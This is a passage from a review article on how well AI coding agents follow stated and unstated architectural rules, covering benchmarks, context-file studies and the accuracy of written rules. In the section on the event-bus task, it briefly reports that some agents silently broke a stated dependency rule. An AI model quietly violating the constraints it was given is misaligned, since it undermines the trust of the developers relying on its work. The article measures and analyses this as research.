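The errors fit this reading. Dente and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the failed runs of two models, and its labels matched a person's on 49 of 50 sampled cases. About 71 per cent of the failures were logic errors, in which the server started but gave wrong answers. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, a quarter of the logic errors were queries that ran but returned the wrong data. In the clinic's system, this could be a query that fails to exclude cancelled appointments. Another fifth were crashes in the database or ORM code. MiniMax-M2.5 had fewer data errors, and half of its logic errors occurred because the Fastify framework rejects certain requests with an empty body.

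The framework mattered almost as much as the structural rules. Averaged over three models and all levels, agents passed 49.3 per cent of assertions with Flask, 25.4 with Django and 24.2 with FastAPI. Flask leaves nearly everything to explicit code. Django finds parts of a program by their conventional locations, and FastAPI derives its checks on incoming data from type annotations, so an agent can write sensible code that the framework handles unexpectedly. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hono, which is about as explicit as the JavaScript framework Express, came last at 18.5 per cent. The gap also depends on the model. Qwen3-Coder-Next in Mini-SWE-Agent scored 74.9 with Flask and 63.1 with FastAPI, while GPT-5-mini in OpenHands scored 72.6 and 24.7.

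### Failing the tests without breaking the rules

In most cases, the agents Dente and colleagues tested built the layers they were told to build and then made mistakes inside them, although the name "constraint decay" could suggest that agents drop rules as the rules pile up. When the researchers ignored the verifiers and counted only the assertions, the average fall was still 28 points, compared with 30 when they included the verifiers. Only 1 per cent of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 194 failed runs, and none of MiniMax-M2.5's 28, failed mainly because of a broken structural rule.

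The agents did not always follow the rules, however. The last column of the table includes points from servers that failed a verifier. For Qwen3-Coder-Next in OpenHands, these servers accounted for 2.4 of the 30.0 points at level 3. For four of the eight combinations, they accounted for none.

The verifiers were also lenient. The layering verifier accepts a program with three of the four layers, and it flags an import only if it comes from a layer above the file's own. The prompt forbids skipping the service layer, but a program whose request handler imports the data-access code directly still passes, because that import points downwards. The agent's upcoming-appointments page in the clinic's system does this. The verifier also can't detect a business decision in the wrong layer, so it would miss a breach of R3.

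Dente and colleagues correctly point out that missed violations could only make the decline look smaller than it was, so the misses don't undermine their claim about scores. The low violation count is still an incomplete measure of how often agents break rules, because it covers upward imports, missing layers and the wrong database or ORM, but not the shortcut that R1 exists to prevent.

The other 20 tasks tested whether the difficulty persists in existing code. Dente and colleagues took five working versions of the same server, all with layers, PostgreSQL and an ORM, and removed a feature such as comments, deleting between 161 and 2,604 lines, for the agent to restore. GPT-5.2 did best, passing every test in 50 per cent of its runs in one agent program and 55 per cent in the other, while Qwen3-Coder-Next stayed below 17 per cent in both. Only behavioural tests were used to judge the code,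 so the results don't show whether the restored features kept to the layers. The prompts didn't mention the layers either, so in that respect these tasks resemble SWE-Shield, a benchmark of design rules that the agent isn't told.

### When a rule blocks the easy solution

Most architectural rules are easy to follow most of the time. For example, an agent that adds a phone number to the clinic's client page has no reason to break R2. A useful test of whether an agent follows a rule is a task whose shortest working solution breaks it.

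*Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation* (Slater, December 2025) reports such a test. The prompt asked for a book-lending service with a hexagonal architecture, in which the business code sits at the centre and may not depend on the database or other outer parts. This is the same rule as R2. The prompt also said that the business code was too slow and required a cache. Casserini and colleagues had used a hypothetical cache to show how an agent might bypass a layer, and Slater gave real models a similar opportunity to do so. A careful programmer would specify in the business code what the cache must be able to do, and put the working cache outside. The quick solution breaks the rule by importing the storage code directly into the business code.

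Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, broke the rule in four of five runs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in one, and GPT-5.1 in none. Claude's violation was importing `time`, a standard Python module. The prompt prohibited external libraries, so this import was arguably allowed.

Slater rightly calls the work a pilot, since it includes only 15 runs. A model that broke the rule 45 per cent of the time would still complete five runs without a violation about one time in twenty. Slater also sent a single prompt and collected the code from the reply, whereas a coding agent could have read files, run checks and corrected itself. Slater acknowledges that the contrast between open and proprietary models in the paper's conclusions is mostly a difference in size. The result does show that a small model can ignore an explicit rule when a conflicting demand follows it.

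Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, tested six models as agents that could write files and run commands. In this August 2026 experiment, the agents built a task-management system with seven components: a router that receives requests, five services (users, projects, tasks, comments and notifications), and an event bus. An event bus is a shared channel where components announce events and listen for them. The services must communicate only through the bus, without calling each other directly or reading each other's data.

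These rules make one feature awkward to build: the system should notify a task's assignee when somebody comments on the task. The comment service has data on the comment, but only the task service has data on the assignee. The rules forbid the easy solution, which is a one-line call from the comment service to the task service.

Agents under every condition struggled with this. In the best programs, the router looked up the assignee and passed the name along when it created the comment. Other programs intercepted the event and republished it with the missing detail, and some silently broke the rule. R1 can create a similar difficulty. If the service package has no function that lists a client's appointments, an agent that follows R1 has to write one there and call it from web, even though a single query in the handler would be enough.

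Canedo's program for checking imports found at least one forbidden dependency in three of the 15 systems built by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in seven of the 15 built by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. These rough rates are for whole systems built from scratch, so they can't be read as rates per change, but they suggest that a capable model from early 2026 sometimes broke a written rule that a simple program could check.

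### Whether the wording of the rules matters

Canedo's main aim was to find out whether the form of a specification affects the result. Each agent received the same architecture in one of five formats:

- prose, like a design document that a senior developer might write;
- diagrams in Mermaid, a text notation for drawings, with a numbered list of constraints and the reasons for the main decisions;
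- the same kind of material plus an OpenAPI file, a formal description of every request and response;
- C4, a notation that breaks a system down into containers and components;
- TypeScript contracts, which give the exact functions each service must offer, together with rules such as a ban on imports between service files.

Five formats, six models and three runs of each made 90 trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then acted as an LLM judge. Without knowing which format the agent had received, it scored each program from 1 to 10 on adherence to the architecture, completeness, code quality and compliance with the constraints. The average overall scores were:

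| Format | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 8.42 | 7.33 | 6.08 | 5.75 | 5.58 | 5.83 |
| Mermaid | 8.50 | 7.17 | 6.92 | 6.00 | 6.42 | 6.42 |
| OpenAPI | 8.42 | 6.58 | 6.83 | 6.50 | 7.25 | 6.92 |
| C4 | 8.33 | 6.83 | 6.75 | 6.83 | 6.42 | 6.67 |
| TypeScript contracts | 8.42 | 7.50 | 6.83 | 6.67 | 7.08 | 4.50 |
| Best minus worst | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 1.67 | 2.42 |

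Canedo concludes that format barely matters for the two strong models, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, which had spreads of 0.17 and 0.92 across formats. The four weaker models had spreads between 0.83 and 2.42, and more structured formats closed part of their gap with the strong models.

The pattern is less clear than that summary suggests. GPT-5 was slightly more sensitive to format than GPT-5-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest spread, but it would fall to 1.09 without one poor result with TypeScript contracts. The study also ran each model only three times per format, which is very few. Sonnet's three programs from the Mermaid specification scored between 7.25 and 9.50, a far wider range than the difference between its average scores for each format. Even if format made no difference, the best and worst of five such averages would still differ by chance. Canedo reports no significance tests and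 calls the interaction exploratory.

The counts of forbidden dependencies somewhat support the idea for smaller models. All three of Haiku's programs from the prose specification broke a rule that the checker could detect, but none of its three from TypeScript contracts did. The contracts may have an unfair advantage because they are the only format that gives the agent the exact functions and data types to write, although Canedo describes all five formats as carrying the same information. An agent that copies these functions and types has fewer decisions to get wrong. Executable specifications such as CodeSpec go further and give the agent checks to run as it works.

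On this evidence, prose seems sufficient for a team with a strong model. Sonnet scored almost the same with prose as with Mermaid, but used an average of 433,000 tokens per system instead of 1,060,000.

Canedo also tested whether the architecture had to be stated, by having Sonnet build the system three more times from only a list of features. All three programs had every feature, but none had an event bus, and the judge's average score for constraint compliance fell from 8.0 to 3.0. Because the judge scored these programs against rules the agent had never seen, the low score shows that a capable model doesn't arrive at a team's particular architecture by itself, not that the agent disobeyed.

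### Two checks that rarely agree

Canedo's automated compliance check scored the same three programs at 96.8 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for those built from prose. The check found almost nothing wrong with the three programs, although the other method had found a serious failure.

Across all 90 trials, the judge's score for constraint compliance was only weakly correlated with the automated score (r = 0.21, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation). The correlation may be weak partly because most programs scored close to 100 per cent on the automated check, so those scores varied little.

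The two methods also differ in which violations they can detect. In 11 trials, the checker found no violation but the judge gave a score of 5 or less. For example, a service received another service as an argument at startup and called it without importing it, which breaks the rule just as an import would. The judge also made mistakes, and in one trial it gave a perfect 10 to a program with a forbidden import.

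Judges also differ from each other. Canedo had GPT-5 score 30 of the programs again. The two judges agreed only moderately about which programs were better, and they agreed least about constraint compliance (r = 0.37), where GPT-5's scores were also 1.27 points higher. This is probably because some violations are unclear, and an experienced architect might hesitate over them too. Canedo counts a router that fetches the assignee for a comment as a clean solution, but also lists coordination between services through the router among the violations the judge caught.

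The headline scores in this experiment are therefore weak evidence about whether agents follow architectural rules. The counts of forbidden imports are stronger evidence, but they miss every violation that doesn't involve an import.

### What written guidance changes

Teams keep an architecture document or a context file and expect it to influence everything the agent does. They rarely write a full specification for each task.

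*Improving LLM-assisted code generation through the use of architectural documents* (Cervantes, Kazman and Cai, 2026) tested the first option in three experiments in which a model wrote a small AI agent. Giving the model an architecture document substantially improved how well the code conformed to the design. When the model also wrote an implementation plan first, the code was more modular and worked better. This is one case study, and a person supervised the model, but the results point in the same direction as Canedo's comparison.

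Context files look less useful in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026). The study tested four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder), each in its vendor's own coding agent, on 138 real tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written context files. The models attempted the tasks with and without the files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 per cent on average, which could easily be chance. Files that the agents generated themselves lowered it by 2 per cent, which could also be chance, and raised costs by more than 20 per cent.

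The agents did follow the instructions in the context files. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Repository overviews, which are common in context files, didn't help the agents find the right files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting context files to what the agent can't learn elsewhere, such as unusual conventions, and R1 to R3 would qualify.

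Other studies of cost and success partly disagree. Ghimire and Damian cite some as finding little or no gain in success from such files at a higher cost, including *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), which compared ways of giving the files to two agents. They also cite an experiment by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files reduced running time and the number of tokens the agents wrote. Success, cost, running time and token counts don't show whether the code respected a design.

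The kind of instruction may matter more than the file. According to Ghimire and Damian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Guardrails beat guidance* that the most helpful rules were prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". Ghimire and Damian point out that dependency rules are prohibitions too. This finding doesn't give a compliance rate, because a rule can help even if agents don't always obey it. But it suggests a simple precaution: the clinic could write R1 as "never import data or domain in web" rather than describe how requests should travel through the system. A prohibition also leaves a reviewer or program less room for interpretation when checking whether the code complies.

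### Long sessions and long lists of rules

An agent has to follow the rules in its context file for the whole session, including in the last function it writes. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether agents do this, using an artificial rule whose violations are easy to count. The context file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Agents never wrote this comment unprompted, so its presence showed that they had followed the rule. McMillan ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, mostly with Sonnet 4.6, and checked 16,050 functions.

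Compliance did not detectably depend on several factors that teams worry about. It was about the same whether the file had 25 lines or 500, whether the rule was at the top, middle or end, and whether the instructions were in one file or several. A second file that contradicted the rule also had no clear effect. The data favoured no effect for file length and contradiction, but for the rule's position and the number of files, the experiment only failed to detect one.

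Compliance fell as a session went on, with the odds dropping by about 5.6 per cent with each further function. At that rate, an agent that started with a 90 per cent chance of complying would have about a 79 per cent chance by the sixteenth function. The actual decline was uneven, with much of it in the first three or four functions, and its shape depended on the task. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it, so it needs confirmation, although it also appeared in a second codebase and with Opus 4.6.

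A comment is only a rough stand-in for an architectural rule. Adding one takes the agent no effort, which should make compliance easier, but it has no connection to the task, which could make it easier to forget. R1, by contrast, concerns the code the agent is writing at that moment.

In very long sessions, agents can lose some of their instructions because many agent programs replace the earlier conversation with a summary when the context window fills up (compaction). *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (October 2026) tracked 269 instructions from recorded coding sessions through this step. Among those that became relevant again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29 per cent) and 26 of the 137 it had kept (19 per cent). This difference could be due to chance. The second figure is perhaps more worrying, because those instructions were still in the agents'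 context.

The number of rules matters too. In a broader test of instruction-following with 15 models, *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) fitted a simple formula to the average chance that a model satisfies any one of *k* simultaneous instructions:

rate(*k*) = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

The rate falls from 72 per cent with one instruction to about 29 per cent with twelve. The best models kept about 98 per cent of their performance with each added instruction, while the worst kept 72 per cent.

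*ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark from October, found a similar decline in coding agents that worked in real repositories. It represents each task as a network of requirements and the relations between them, such as which step must come first. In the smallest tasks, agents met every requirement in 9.4 per cent of runs with the agent program Cline and 11.2 per cent with OpenCode. In the largest, the figures were 2.7 and 4.2 per cent. Some decline is inevitable because a run succeeds only if it meets every requirement. An agent that keeps each of 20 independent rules 95 per cent of the time will keep all 20 in only 36 per cent of its attempts. But agents also often carried out the right steps in the wrong order, or, as with the clinic's stray query, chose the most direct repair and neglected an engineering requirement that had priority over it.

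This complicates McMillan's finding about file length. The longer files in that experiment contained more surrounding material, but McMillan measured compliance with only one very simple instruction. A 500-line file may not reduce compliance with one easy rule and still contain more rules than an agent can follow at once. Teams can most safely assume that length alone matters less than the number of rules that apply to the same piece of code.

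### Why these findings are compatible

Dente and colleagues found that structural requirements lower an agent's score, while Canedo found that a stated architecture raises it. The scores measure different things. Dente and colleagues mainly test whether the server gives the right answers, so an agent can build the layers as told and still lose points for wrong database queries. Canedo's judge looks largely at whether the program has the intended structure. Canedo's system also keeps all its data in memory, so the agents never had to write the database code that caused most of the losses in Dente and colleagues' experiment.

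The same distinction explains how an architecture document can improve conformance while context files leave the success rate unchanged. Gloaguen and colleagues count a task as solved if the tests pass. The clinic's upcoming-appointments page passed its tests despite the forbidden import, so a context file that made every agent respect R1 would not raise the success rate.

Stronger models appear to follow stated rules better in the experiments by Slater and Canedo. But Ghimire and Damian cite work by Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) in which more capable models tended to write more bloated and tightly coupled code, and detailed prompts did not prevent this. These findings can both be true, since code can be bloated or tightly coupled without breaking a stated rule.

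Gloaguen and colleagues report that agents follow instructions well, while McMillan finds lapses within a few functions. Gloaguen and colleagues count an agent as compliant if it uses the recommended package tool once or twice in a task, whereas McMillan records a failure if an agent marks fifteen functions and forgets the sixteenth. Anyone who wants to preserve an architectural invariant needs the stricter standard, because a single handler that bypasses service is enough to show clients their cancelled appointments.

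## Do agents respect design rules nobody told them?

Most of what a team cares about isn't in any context file, so an agent has to infer it from the code, the project's history or general good practice. Canedo's agents never came up with the event bus when nobody mentioned it, but they started from an empty folder. An existing repository contains clues, such as handlers that already follow R1.

SWE-Shield, a benchmark from April 2026, measures how often agents' changes follow such unwritten rules. Yu, Wang and colleagues built it on SWE-bench (*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, 2026). SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a real issue (a bug report or feature request) from an open-source project and evaluates the agent's patch, the set of edits it submits, only by running tests on it.

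### A fix that Django had already reverted

The main example in the paper comes from the web framework Django. Some queries returned the same row more than once, so a developer added a call to `distinct()`, which removes duplicates. The patch passed the tests and the project accepted it, but developers later reverted it because it did not handle duplicates correctly with PostgreSQL. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until the reviewers of a new pull request compared three solutions and chose `Exists()`, which only checks whether a matching row exists.

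The same issue is now a SWE-bench task. Yu and colleagues gave it to Live-SWE-agent, an agent program, running Gemini 3 Pro, and the agent also added `distinct()`. Its patch passed every test, so it counts as a success on SWE-bench even though the maintainers had rejected that fix.

The case is not a pure example of a design rule, because the patch misbehaves on a common database and a test on PostgreSQL might have caught it. The clinic's R1 is harder to protect with tests, because a handler that breaks it can still return the right page.

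### From review comments to constraints

Maintainers often voice this kind of knowledge only when they review someone's pull request. Yu and colleagues wrote a program called DesignHunter that uses language models to collect it in two stages:

1. DesignHunter splits each review thread into groups of six comments, and a model extracts every design suggestion along with the reviewer's reasons. The program then compares the code before and after the review to decide whether the author adopted the suggestion.
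2. It groups suggestions that address the same problem, mainly by their meaning and partly by whether they come from the same thread or pull request. A model merges each group into one design constraint or splits it into several.

A constraint describes a design problem and one or more acceptable solutions. Each solution comes with example code and the conditions under which it applies. For the clinic, the problem might be how a page gets appointments, and the solution might be to call service. The researchers left out plain bug descriptions and simple style rules.

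DesignHunter extracted 10,885 constraints. Yu and colleagues linked 2,458 of them to SWE-bench issues, either because the constraint came from the review of the pull request that resolved the issue or because its meaning resembled that of the resolving patch. Two annotators checked every link and a third settled disagreements, which left 1,787 constraints for 495 issues in six projects. Django and SymPy come from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened set of tasks. Ansible, Teleport, Flipt and Open Library come from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 198 lines, compared with 13 in Verified.

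Three language models then judge each patch against each of its constraints. They vote "satisfied", "violated" or "neutral", which means that the constraint doesn't apply to what the patch changed. Unless two of them agree on one of the first two labels, the result is neutral. Yu and colleagues report three rates, which add up to 100 per cent:

- the satisfaction rate is the share of patches to which at least one constraint applies and which satisfy all that apply;
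- the violation rate is the share that violate at least one applicable constraint;
- the neutral rate is the share to which none of the constraints applies.

### High pass rates, middling compliance

Yu and colleagues tested seven combinations of agent program and model, all from 2025. The figures are percentages of patches.

| Tasks | Agent program and model | Passed tests | Satisfied | Violated | Neutral |
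|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 42 | 40 | 19 |
| Pro | SWE-agent, Kimi-K2 | 18 | 41 | 43 | 16 |
| Pro | SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 30 | 39 | 41 | 20 |
| Pro | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 50 | 37 | 13 |
| Verified | Lingxi, Kimi-K2 | 70 | 33 | 43 | 24 |
| Verified | Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74 | 39 | 37 | 24 |
| Verified | Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77 | 43 | 36 | 21 |

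A few of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The text gives the best pass rate as 76 per cent, but its components add up to 77, and the two middle figures for GPT-5 may be swapped. Neither problem changes the main finding that, on the Verified tasks, agents passed the tests about three times in four and satisfied the design constraints in 33 to 43 per cent of cases.

The satisfaction rates are low partly because the totals include neutral cases, where no constraint applied. Among patches to which at least one unwritten constraint applied, between 43 and 57 per cent satisfied every applicable constraint.

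A better model helped much more with the tests than with the design. On the Pro tasks, where every model ran in the same agent program, the pass rate more than tripled from the weakest model to the strongest, while design satisfaction varied by less than 12 points. The models also tended to break different constraints. Of the 377 constraints that at least one model violated, only 35 were violated by all four.

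Yu and colleagues then asked whether patches that pass the tests are more likely to respect the design. They measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The highest value was 0.1157 and none of the associations was statistically significant, so passing the tests is almost no indication that a patch respects the design.

The true link may be somewhat stronger, because errors in either measurement push V towards zero. In all three runs on the Verified tasks, patches that passed were more often satisfactory than patches that failed (36 against 24 per cent for Lingxi). The tests are also imperfect. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) relaxed tests in SWE-bench Verified that seemed to require more than the issue did, then regraded 2,186 failed patches. Roughly half or more passed.

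Telling the agents about the constraints helped only a little. Yu and colleagues gave each agent the constraints for its issue and asked it to revise its patch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved most, but its violation rate fell only 6.35 percentage points, to 30.8 per cent. Every other model's rate stayed above that. All the models except GPT-5 also passed fewer tests after the revision. In one case, the agent recognised that it should reuse the project's existing code for minimum and maximum values but still wrote its own for some situations.

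### How much the violation rate can bear

Not knowing the rules therefore explains only some of the violations. The rest could come from agents that can't apply a constraint they have read, or from judges that flag violations where people would not.

Yu and colleagues had two experts check the judges' verdicts on 318 patches, and the experts agreed with 80.8 per cent of the verdicts. At least two of the three judges agreed 95 per cent of the time, but three judges picking among three labels at random would do so 78 per cent of the time. An issue has 3.6 constraints on average, and one violation is enough to fail a patch. If the judges wrongly saw a violation in 5 per cent of constraint checks, they would fail about 17 per cent of flawless patches.

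Yu and colleagues say in a footnote that they did not categorise the 1,787 constraints, so we don't know how many are architectural. They describe a mixture of error handling, logging, performance trade-offs, consistent interfaces and reuse of existing functions. In another of their examples, Django's maintainers wanted a file-locking function to catch only one specific error, and the agent caught a whole family of errors. That rule is sensible, but it governs a few lines of code rather than which parts of the system may use which others. Reuse of existing functions is closer to architecture. None of the worked examples is a dependency rule like R1, so the violation rate can't tell us how often agents break layering rules.

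Some of the constraints also depend on hindsight, because a reviewer may have first stated them when reviewing the pull request that resolved the issue. The agent works on the code as it was before that review. It can sometimes infer the constraint from older code, but in other cases it would have to predict a maintainer's opinion.

Human programmers also miss design rules nobody told them. Many of the constraints come from reviews in which a patch's author adopted a reviewer's suggestion, which usually means the first version didn't follow it. Yu and colleagues did not score the human patches, but they note that some of the accepted ones don't fully respect the constraints either.

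The nearest thing to a human score comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review pull requests without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of the human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the agent patches that passed the tests. The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to bugs. The models tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

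So people would probably score well below 100 per cent on SWE-Shield, though perhaps above the agents. As METR points out, human authors usually revise after feedback, while the agents had a single attempt, so even that comparison would favour people.

### Unwritten rules that a program can check

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, avoided the problem of the judge by using automatic checks. They collected 160 norms from six Python projects, wrote checks for them, and used the checks on 121 coding tasks. In a test on patches of known quality, the checks rejected no good patches and missed only misleading documentation.

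This October 2026 study used three small, cheap models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With no extra guidance, they complied on average with 43 to 52 per cent of the norms that the task description left out. This is again about half, although the study used a very different method.

The agents met 88 to 96 per cent of norms about behaviour, such as keeping old interfaces working, but only 25 to 34 per cent of norms about the rest of a contribution, such as tests, documentation and changelogs. These figures count stated and unstated norms together. In one task, Qwen added an option to the Jinja template library and passed all 171 functional checks, but left out the changelog entry that Jinja's contribution guide requires. A run in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) also produced a patch that passed the whole test suite but broke the project's guidelines.

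An architectural invariant has something in common with both kinds. As with a changelog, an agent can break R1 without failing any test, but the evidence for R1 is in the code beside the agent's work. One of He and colleagues' cases suggests nearby evidence may not be enough. The text-encoding library Tiktoken repairs certain malformed characters before it retries a lower-level encoder, and a comment explains why. DeepSeek added a second route to that encoder that skips the repair, and its patch passed all 18 functional checks. The clinic's upcoming-appointments page has the same flaw.

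Judge error is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the violations that remained in SWE-Shield after the agents had seen the constraints, because a study that used automatic checks instead of a language-model judge also found violations. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the same university, turned review comments into executable tests and told the agents each constraint in advance. Of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 (34 per cent) still broke the constraint. The figure is higher because the team built every task so that a natural-looking repair could break the constraint.

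### Senior SWE-Bench and current models

Newer models have replaced all the ones Yu and colleagues tested. The best recent evidence comes from *Senior SWE-Bench*, which the data company Snorkel AI released in July 2026 with researchers from Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It scores design quality, but together with other things. Its 100 tasks come from pull requests in 12 open-source projects. The instructions are written like a colleague's chat messages, which describe what should happen and leave the design to the agent.

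To keep unstated expectations fair, Snorkel AI limits its tests to the requested behaviour, general good practice with no defensible alternative, and "load-bearing codebase practices", meaning consistent patterns that affect how the software works. An agent breaks such a practice if it invents a new login system for one address when the project already has one, but not if it names a folder `stages` where the original author wrote `steps`. This is close to Perry and Wolf's distinction between the load-bearing and the decorative, and R1 would arguably count as load-bearing.

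A solution counts as a *basic* solve if it passes tests written in advance and, for new features, also passes tests that another agent writes to fit the submitted code. To count as a *tasteful* solve, it must also satisfy a task-specific rubric, stay reasonably short, fit the codebase's practices and compare acceptably with an expert's solution. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, grade the last two criteria, and an average score above 2 out of 5 passes.

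Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* leaderboard listed 23 models in late November 2026. The last column here is the share of basic solves that were also tasteful.

| Model | Basic solves (%) | Tasteful solves (%) | Tasteful share of basic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 61.8 | 39.3 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0 | 36.8 | 61 |
| Fable 5.1 | 57.9 | 34.7 | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4 | 27.7 | 49 |
| Grok 4.7 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 55 |
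| Opus 4.8 | 44.2 | 30.5 | 69 |
| Opus 4.7 | 46.8 | 18.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1 | 16.8 | 41 |

Current models are clearly better than those from early 2026 on both counts, but more than a third of the best model's working solutions still fell short on quality. The share of working solutions that are tasteful has also not risen steadily. Opus 4.8 solved fewer tasks than Opus 5.5, but a larger share of its solutions were tasteful.

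The quality verdicts are less reliable than the decimal places in the scores imply. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Luu had the original judge, Sonnet 4.6, grade the same solutions ten times, and its verdict on whether a solution was tasteful differed from the official one 23 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol judged fewer than half as many solutions tasteful. The length limit also causes odd results. On a task with a one-line reference fix, Opus 4.7 failed with what looks like the same fix spread over several lines.

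Luu examined the first version of the benchmark. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes changes made on 30 July, including three runs per model and the panel of two judges. Ehrenberg, who leads the project, says the panel grades more consistently and slightly more harshly, but gives no new figure to compare with Luu's 23 per cent.

Most of the instability came from the comparison with the expert's solution, where the verdict flipped 32 per cent of the time. The verdict on codebase practices, which is much closer to an architectural invariant, flipped only 5 per cent of the time. The leaderboard combines the two, so a working solution that isn't tasteful may break the project's conventions or may just be long-winded. Some breaches of convention don't show up in the gap between working and tasteful solutions, because the tests for load-bearing practices count towards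 the basic solve.

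## Are the rules written for agents true, and do agents break them?

In the experiments on stated rules, researchers wrote the rules themselves and mostly had agents start from an empty folder, with no older code that could break the rules. But a team that adds R1 to a context file may have code that has broken the rule for years, and an agent will read both the rule and the code.

Ghimire and Damian published the largest check of such files in November 2026. They compared the architectural content of context files from 3,346 open-source projects with the projects' code and history. They also examined whether commits (saved sets of changes) made with an agent's help break the written rules more often than other commits.

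### How the comparison worked

Ghimire and Damian started from a public dataset of 36,710 GitHub projects that leaves out tutorials and homework. They kept the projects with a context file that agents load by default and that names at least one path. The sample covers ten programming languages and ends in early 2026.

The study covered two kinds of statement. One is the path claim, which names a folder or file, as in "API handlers live in src/server/routes/". A program extracted 41,090 path claims and looked for each path in the project.

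A keyword search for dependency rules found 1,645 candidate sentences. Claude Opus 5.5 picked out those that stated a rule and translated each into a list of folders and the imports forbidden there. Ghimire then compared every translation with the original sentence and the repository. This left 184 checkable rules from 115 projects. Of these, 126 restrict imports between parts of a project, as R1 and R2 do, and 58 restrict the use of an outside library.

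An ordinary program, rather than the language model, checked whether the code obeyed each rule. It read the import statements in the source files and ignored tests, examples and copied third-party code. Ghimire inspected every rule that the program reported as broken on the day the rule was written. A second reviewer accepted 49 of those 51 verdicts but could see Ghimire's judgements, so the two reviews were not independent.

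### Directions to files are mostly right

The program could not find 5.3 per cent of the paths in context files. Many of these were false alarms, such as example paths or paths on a user's own computer. In a sample of 180 missing paths, 42 per cent were real errors, which gives an estimated error rate of 2.2 per cent for all paths. The figure for README files, which introduce a project to human readers, was 3.5 per cent. Ghimire and Damian regard the two rates as similar.

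They then followed 44,732 claims that were correct when written, for a median of 1.7 months. In that time 1,151 went stale because someone moved or deleted the path. Developers or their agents removed or corrected 706 of these (61 per cent), mostly in the same commit that changed the code. The other 445 were still wrong when the observation ended, and had been for a median of 59 days.

An experiment from the same month may explain why late repairs are rare. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three outdated instructions from real projects, leaving each one stale, correcting it or removing it. Two models, one of them Claude Sonnet 5.5, worked on fixing bugs in 732 runs. When the file contained a stale test command, agents ran it in 78 of 80 runs. They worked around the failure within a few steps and fixed the bug in nearly every run, but they never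 corrected the file, so the next agent would hit the same error.

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, coined the term "context rot" for the gradual divergence between a context file and the project it describes. They ran an existing README checker on 356 repositories and found that 23.0 per cent had at least one stale reference to a function, file or other piece of code.

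That figure is much higher than 2.2 per cent, but it counts repositories rather than references. Of 18,048 references that had once been valid, the checker reported 230 (1.27 per cent) as stale. An author inspected 50 of those and found that only 32 were actually stale. The method also misses references that people added in later edits. Treude and Baltes left architectural claims as an open question, which Ghimire and Damian took up.

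### Rules that were never true

Dependency rules were much less accurate than paths. Ghimire confirmed that 33 of the 184 rules (18 per cent) did not hold on the day they were written. In 26 of the 33 cases, every import that broke the rule was older than the project's first context file. Most of the 33 rules were also added in commits with no trace of an agent, so agents were not the usual cause of the inaccurate rules.

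One project written in Go forbids its business code to import `encoding/json`, the language's standard package for a common data format. The business code contained 107 such imports when the rule was written, and still had 107 in early 2026. These are some of the other rules:

| Rule, shortened | Language | Forbidden imports when written | In early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not import MUI, which we are removing | TypeScript | 132 | 74 |
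| hopsworks_common must not import hsfs or hsml | Python | 127 | 124 |
| pwndbg/dbg_mod never imports aglib | Python | 30 | 31 |
| No dependencies on the legacy folder pkg/og | Go | 21 | 21 |
| io depends only on core | C++ | 0 | 0 |

The true share of broken rules is probably higher than 18 per cent. Ghimire examined 40 rules that had passed the check and found the program had missed a violation in five. If that sample is typical, about 16 of the 129 rules that seemed to hold throughout were broken too, which would raise the share to roughly a quarter.

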